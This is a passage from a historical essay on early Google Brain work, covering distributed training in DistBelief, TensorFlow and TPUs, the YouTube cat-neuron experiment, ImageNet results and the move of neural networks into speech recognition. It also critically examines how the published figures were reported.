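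The standard objection to synchronous training was that a few slow machines would hold up the rest. Chen and colleagues confirmed this. With 100 machines, the 98th gradient usually arrived within two seconds, but the last one usually did not, and in the worst case it took 310 seconds. To avoid the wait, they added a few backup machines. If training needs 96 gradients per step, 100 machines compute one each, and the parameter server uses the first 96 to arrive and discards the other four.

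In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this method was about half a percentage point more accurate than asynchronous training. It was 6 hours faster with 106 machines and 18 hours faster with 212, but 3 hours slower with 53. On a second network, which generated images, asynchronous training with 8 or 16 machines gave worse results than training on a single machine.

Sandblaster had already used a similar backup trick in 2012, so the DistBelief team could in principle have tried it with SGD. It might have helped them less, because each replica was spread over several machines, any of which could delay it. Asynchronous training was a reasonable choice for that hardware. But the 2016 results suggest that it was a compromise, and that people had overlooked its drawbacks because they were surprised it worked at all.

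### TensorFlow and Google's own chips

By then Google was replacing DistBelief with TensorFlow, which it released to the public in 2015. Abadi and colleagues say that the parameter server had worked well for them but was too hard to change. Trying a new training method meant editing its C++ code, and most researchers preferred simpler languages such as Python. TensorFlow represents the parameters and the rules for updating them in the same diagram of calculations as the network itself, so researchers could change the training method, or switch between synchronous and asynchronous training, without changing the core of the system. Within about a year, more than 60 teams at Google had used TensorFlow.

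Abadi and colleagues, who had worked on DistBelief, also described how the hardware had changed. They wrote that one leading image recognition result in 2012 had taken 16,000 processor cores three days, and another had taken two GPUs six days. The tasks were different, so the figures are not directly comparable.

Google's own chips grew out of a calculation Dean made about speech recognition. The team had a new system that was much more accurate than the one in use, and Dean worked out that Google would need to double its number of computers if 100 million people talked to their phones for three minutes a day. He has said that he made up the inputs, and they vary between tellings. Tonuno's summary of a talk from February 2026 gives a billion people. The conclusion was still persuasive, and by 2015 Google was installing its first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip designed for the simple,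 low-precision arithmetic that neural networks need. Dean says it was 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and GPUs of the day.

That chip could only run networks that Google had already trained. The next version, in 2017, could also train networks, and Google connected 256 of the chips with dedicated links. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, say that these links made synchronous training practical across all of the chips. Identical chips on a fast private network seldom wait long for one another, so the main reason for accepting out-of-date corrections was gone.

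Google trained Gemini 2.5 synchronously on several groups of 8,960 chips in different data centres, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), even though hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour. Such failures waste more computing time as the number of chips grows, and in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) a Google team proposed going back to separate copies of the model that send their updates to a central server without waiting for each other. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, splitting the work among 16 copies raised the share of time spent on useful training from 40% to 86%.

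## The first results in images and speech

The experiment that made Google Brain famous was first reported in December 2011. It tested the idea Ng had taken from Hinton's napkin, that most learning has to come from unlabelled data. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012) asked whether a network could learn to detect faces without labels showing which pictures contained one.

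### Ten million frames from YouTube

Le and colleagues took one random frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. Each frame was a colour image of 200 by 200 pixels, about 39 times the area of the 32-by-32 images then common in such research. A standard face-detection program found faces in less than 3% of 100,000 small patches of the frames.

The network had nine layers, in three stages of three. In the first layer of each stage, each unit responded to a pattern in one small patch of its input. The second layer pooled neighbouring outputs so that the network could still detect a pattern if it moved slightly, and the third evened out differences in contrast. The network learned separate filters for each position in the image, whereas many image networks reuse the same filters throughout. This is one reason it had about a billion parameters, compared with around 10 million in the other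 large networks mentioned in the paper.

Le and colleagues trained the network without labels, using two targets that did not involve faces or cats. First, each stage had to compute features from which it could rebuild its input, so it could not simply discard important information. Second, a penalty favoured describing each picture with only a few active groups of features. Suppose a picture contains two patterns, with strengths 3 and 4. The penalty is √(3² + 4²) = 5 if their filters belong to the same group, and 3 + 4 = 7 if they belong to different groups. Training therefore tends to group patterns that occur together, and a group can keep responding when the details of a picture change.

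Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16 processor cores each. DistBelief ran five copies of the network at once, each on 169 machines, for a total of 845 machines with 13,520 cores. The other 155 machines probably held the shared parameters, which the team had divided into 256 parts.

### How the team found a face neuron

Le and colleagues then looked for a single unit, or "neuron", that responded to faces. They collected 37,000 test images, 13,026 of faces and the rest of random objects. For every neuron, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest output, counted an image as a face if the output was above the threshold, and kept the threshold that gave the best accuracy. They repeated the search for human bodies and cat faces, using other test images in the same proportions.

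| Detector | Faces | Human bodies | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Best neuron before any training | 67.0% | 66.5% | 66.0% |
| Best simple filter | 74.0% | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| Best K-means feature | 72.5% | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| Best neuron after training | 81.7% | 76.7% | 74.8% |

The simple filters were patches cut from the training pictures, and the table shows the best of 100,000. K-means, which had beaten deeper networks at Stanford, clearly lost this time, although it also ran on 1,000 machines for three days. But the test did not suit K-means, because the pictures had to be shrunk to 40 pixels square and each feature was tested on its own. In the Stanford experiments, a classifier had combined thousands of its features.

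The most convincing part of the paper is a control experiment in which Le and colleagues used a face-detection program to remove every training picture where it found a face, then trained the network again. The best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best simple filter. So the original neuron had learned something from pictures with faces in them and was not just responding to common round shapes.

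Le and colleagues chose the neuron and its threshold using the same labelled images on which they reported the 81.7% score. Picking the best of many candidates this way usually inflates the score, but luck can explain little of this result. With 37,000 images, chance moves a score by only about a quarter of a percentage point, and the same search through the untrained network found nothing better than 67.0%.

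The search limits what the result means. Nothing inside the network marked this neuron as the one for faces, and the team needed thousands of labelled images to find it. Similarly, training without labels produced a neuron whose output tends to be higher for cats, which is a more accurate description than Dean's remark to Markoff that the network "basically invented the concept of a cat". According to Lewis-Kraus, the same network also responded strongly to something like a cross between an ottoman and a goat, but nobody had labelled images of that shape with which to measure the network's accuracy.

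The cat neuron was the weakest of the three. Always answering "no" is wrong 35.2% of the time, and the cat neuron was wrong 25.2% of the time, so it removed a little over a quarter of the errors. The face neuron removed nearly half. The ghostly cat face that appeared in the newspapers was an image Le and colleagues had computed to make the neuron respond as strongly as possible, not a picture from YouTube.

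### Where the ImageNet gain came from

The cat neuron was wrong about a quarter of cat pictures, so it had little practical use. ImageNet was a more practical test, in which the network had to name the object in a photograph. Le and colleagues started with a network that had already learned features from unlabelled YouTube and ImageNet pictures. They put a classifier for each category on top, trained the classifiers on labelled ImageNet pictures, and then adjusted the whole network. For comparison, they trained another network from random starting parameters, using only the labelled pictures.

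| Test accuracy | 10,000 categories | 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Google's network, labelled pictures only | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Google's network with unsupervised pretraining | 19.2% | 15.8% |

People quoted a 70% improvement, which was the relative rise in accuracy from 9.3% to 15.8% on the longer list. The network was still wrong about five pictures in six, but random guessing would be right less than 0.005% of the time. About two thirds of the gain, 4.3 of the 6.5 percentage points, came without any pretraining. On the shorter list, the network did slightly worse than the earlier record without pretraining and beat it with pretraining.

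The 9.3% record also seems to have been fairly easy to beat. Without pretraining, the network beat it by 46% but fell short of the 16.7% record. Different groups had set the two records with different methods, and the method behind the 16.7% record might have done well on 22,000 categories too.

These results are weaker evidence for the benefits of network size than they seem, because Le and colleagues did not report training smaller versions of the same network on ImageNet, which would have been the direct test. In the face experiment, they varied the number of filters and found that accuracy changed only slightly. Dean and colleagues reported an ImageNet accuracy of "over 15%" for their network with 1.7 billion parameters, but they referred readers to the paper by Le and colleagues for details, so this may not be a separate result. Either way, the figure is no evidence that going beyond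 a billion parameters helped.

### What Google and the newspapers said

Google announced the work on its blog in June 2012. In the post, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I*, Dean and Ng (2012) attributed the 70% improvement to adding the web's vast supply of unlabelled data to a much more limited set of labelled data. But their team's own control experiment had shown that most of the gain did not depend on the unlabelled data. The labelled set was also large, with about 14 million pictures. Half of these were for training, so the network learned from about 7 million labelled pictures and 10 million YouTube frames. Dean and Ng's explanation fits the 10,000-category result much better, but the improvement there was only 15%.

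The post understandably emphasized unlabelled data, since the cat neuron was a striking result of training without labels. But that emphasis would have misled readers about which part of the method was working best.

The press made some errors. Markoff wrote of 16,000 processors, while the headline of his article put the number of computers needed to identify a cat at 16,000. The correct figure is 16,000 cores in 1,000 computers. He also wrote that the network had roughly doubled the previous accuracy on ImageNet, and Lewis-Kraus later wrote that the team's object recognition had improved "by an order of magnitude", or about tenfold. Both claims are well above the actual improvement of 70%.

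The team's two founding papers, one on the image experiment and one on DistBelief, do not discuss the risks of AI, and neither does the June 2012 post.

Ng was more careful in Markoff's article than in the blog post. He said it would be fantastic if running current algorithms on a larger scale were enough, but added that "my gut feeling is that we still don't quite have the right algorithm yet".

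He was right about the algorithm in the cat paper. Later that year, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described a network that learned from 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. Its first choice was right 60.3% of the time and its top five choices included the correct answer 81.1% of the time, considerably better than the previous best results. These scores are not comparable with Google's 15.8%, because choosing among 1,000 categories is much easier than choosing among 22,000. But the network used supervised training and had only 60 million parameters, about a seventeenth as many as Google's.

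Part of the difference in size arises because a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so it needs far fewer parameters to cover a picture. Researchers were already using this design in the 1990s, so the "right algorithm" that Ng thought was missing already existed. It needed more labelled pictures and faster chips.

This result counted against Google's billion-parameter approach and the idea that the next step was a much bigger network fed with unlabelled data. It did not undermine the general argument for scale, because 60 million parameters was still large. By Dean and Ng's account, most networks until then had between 1 and 10 million connections. Google hired all three researchers within months, which suggests that it drew a similar conclusion.

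### Speech recognition on a single GPU

Google's first deep learning product recognised speech, and the work behind it began outside the Brain team. Vanhoucke (2013), in *Acoustic Modeling and Deep Learning*, dates that work to the summer of 2011, when Navdeep Jaitly, one of Hinton's students, came to Google as an intern. Vanhoucke, who had been a technical lead in speech recognition, says GPUs made their first experiment possible, because it would have taken a year on an ordinary processor. The Brain team was writing DistBelief, a parallel system, that same year, but Vanhoucke says nobody was seriously looking at parallel methods at the time, so the two groups probably had little contact at first.

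In a speech recogniser of that period, an acoustic model estimated which sound each short slice of audio contained, a pronunciation dictionary linked sounds to words, and a language model favoured likely sequences of words. The acoustic model was usually a Gaussian mixture model, which describes each sound as a blend of bell curves. In *Google voice search*, Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015) say this model was the industry standard for 30 years.

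In *Application of Pretrained Deep Neural Networks to Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2012), Jaitly, Nguyen and colleagues replaced the speech recogniser's mixture model with a neural network and kept the rest of the system. For Voice Search, the network had four hidden layers of 2,560 units each. It took in 11 overlapping slices of sound at a time and chose among 7,969 categories, each a small part of a speech sound.

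The researchers trained the speech network on about 5,800 hours of recordings. Most had no human transcripts, so the network learned from labels produced by Google's existing recogniser, which it later outperformed. People transcribed the test recordings by hand. The researchers measured performance by word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken.

| Word error rate | Voice Search | YouTube |
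|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture model | 16.0% | 52.3% |
| Neural network | 12.3% | 47.6% |
| Neural network after further tuning, combined with the old model | 11.8% | 46.2% |

The network alone removed 23% of the errors in Voice Search and 9% on YouTube, where the recordings were much harder to transcribe. The Voice Search result is strong because the old model had learned from far more data. However, the two models were not compared on the same input, since the network received the sound in a less processed form. Using less processed sound was part of the method's appeal, because the network could learn features that engineers had previously designed.

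Jaitly and colleagues pretrained their network without labels, as a deep belief network, but did not report results without this step. This method had given researchers a reason to try neural networks again, but Vanhoucke wrote in his 2013 slides that it had since turned out to be "essentially irrelevant". So in speech as well as images, the early work relied on unlabelled data more than it needed to.

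### What Brain contributed to speech

Jaitly and colleagues trained each network on one GPU, without DistBelief. In their paper, they thanked Hinton for helpful discussions but did not thank Ng, Dean or Corrado or list them as authors. Credit for the 23% improvement therefore goes to the speech team and its intern, even though Google later listed the paper among the Brain team's publications. The same list includes the paper by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, which came out before any of them had a permanent job at Google.

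The Brain team could help speed up training. Jaitly and colleagues made six passes through a third of the Voice Search recordings, then four passes through all of them. Each full pass took about 321 hours, so the training took roughly 1,900 hours, or 80 days. They called training time a significant hurdle to wider use. DistBelief trained a very similar network more than ten times faster than a GPU, which would have greatly helped anyone wanting to try new designs or languages.

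But Dean and colleagues measured accuracy on single slices of sound, not word errors. Their result shows that DistBelief could produce an equally good acoustic model sooner, but not that it made Google's speech recognition more accurate. The two groups were working together by then. Andrew Senior co-wrote both papers, and Dean and colleagues thanked two of the other speech researchers, Patrick Nguyen and Vanhoucke. By June 2013 Vanhoucke had moved to a deep learning team.

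This overlap helps explain why later accounts give Brain more credit. Lewis-Kraus writes that Brain's speech-recognition team replaced part of its old system with a neural network and got the best quality improvements anyone had seen in 20 years. The improvement was real, but the team behind it in 2011 was Google's speech team, which was working on a method that researchers at Toronto, Microsoft and IBM were also developing.

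### From the test to Android phones

Google put a neural network into the speech recognition of Android Jelly Bean in the summer of 2012. Vanhoucke (2012) announced it that August in *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning*, where he said the research reduced the error rate by over 20% and cited the paper by Jaitly and colleagues. He opened with the cat detector and presented the speech system as a step towards making that technology useful, which may have encouraged readers to think the two came from the same project.

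ETCentric's *Google Improves Voice Recognition with Neural Algorithms* (2013) put the reduction in errors at about 25% compared with earlier versions of Android. VentureBeat's *Google has slashed its speech recognition word error* (2017) reported that the word error rate had fallen by more than 30% since 2012, which Dean attributed to neural networks. Google slides that give the same figure cite posts from 2012 and 2015, so the fall is probably due to later networks as well as the first one. VentureBeat also mentions an 8% word error rate that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced in 2015. Subtracting this from the 16.0% in the paper would be a mistake, because the two figures may come from quite different recordings.

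The paper is stronger evidence than even a consistent series of product figures would be, because Jaitly and colleagues compared the old and new models on the same recordings. Differences between speakers and phones therefore could not explain the gap. Product error rates could change between two versions of Android because Google altered the language model, the training data or the way the software handled noise, or because people bought phones with better microphones or started asking for different things.

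The launch shows that the network was fast and reliable enough for ordinary use, which the paper could not show. A network that takes 80 days to train on a GPU might also have been too slow to keep up with speech, but the team had found ways to run it in real time on ordinary processors. Vanhoucke told reporters that it was a surprise to do so much better "by just changing the model".
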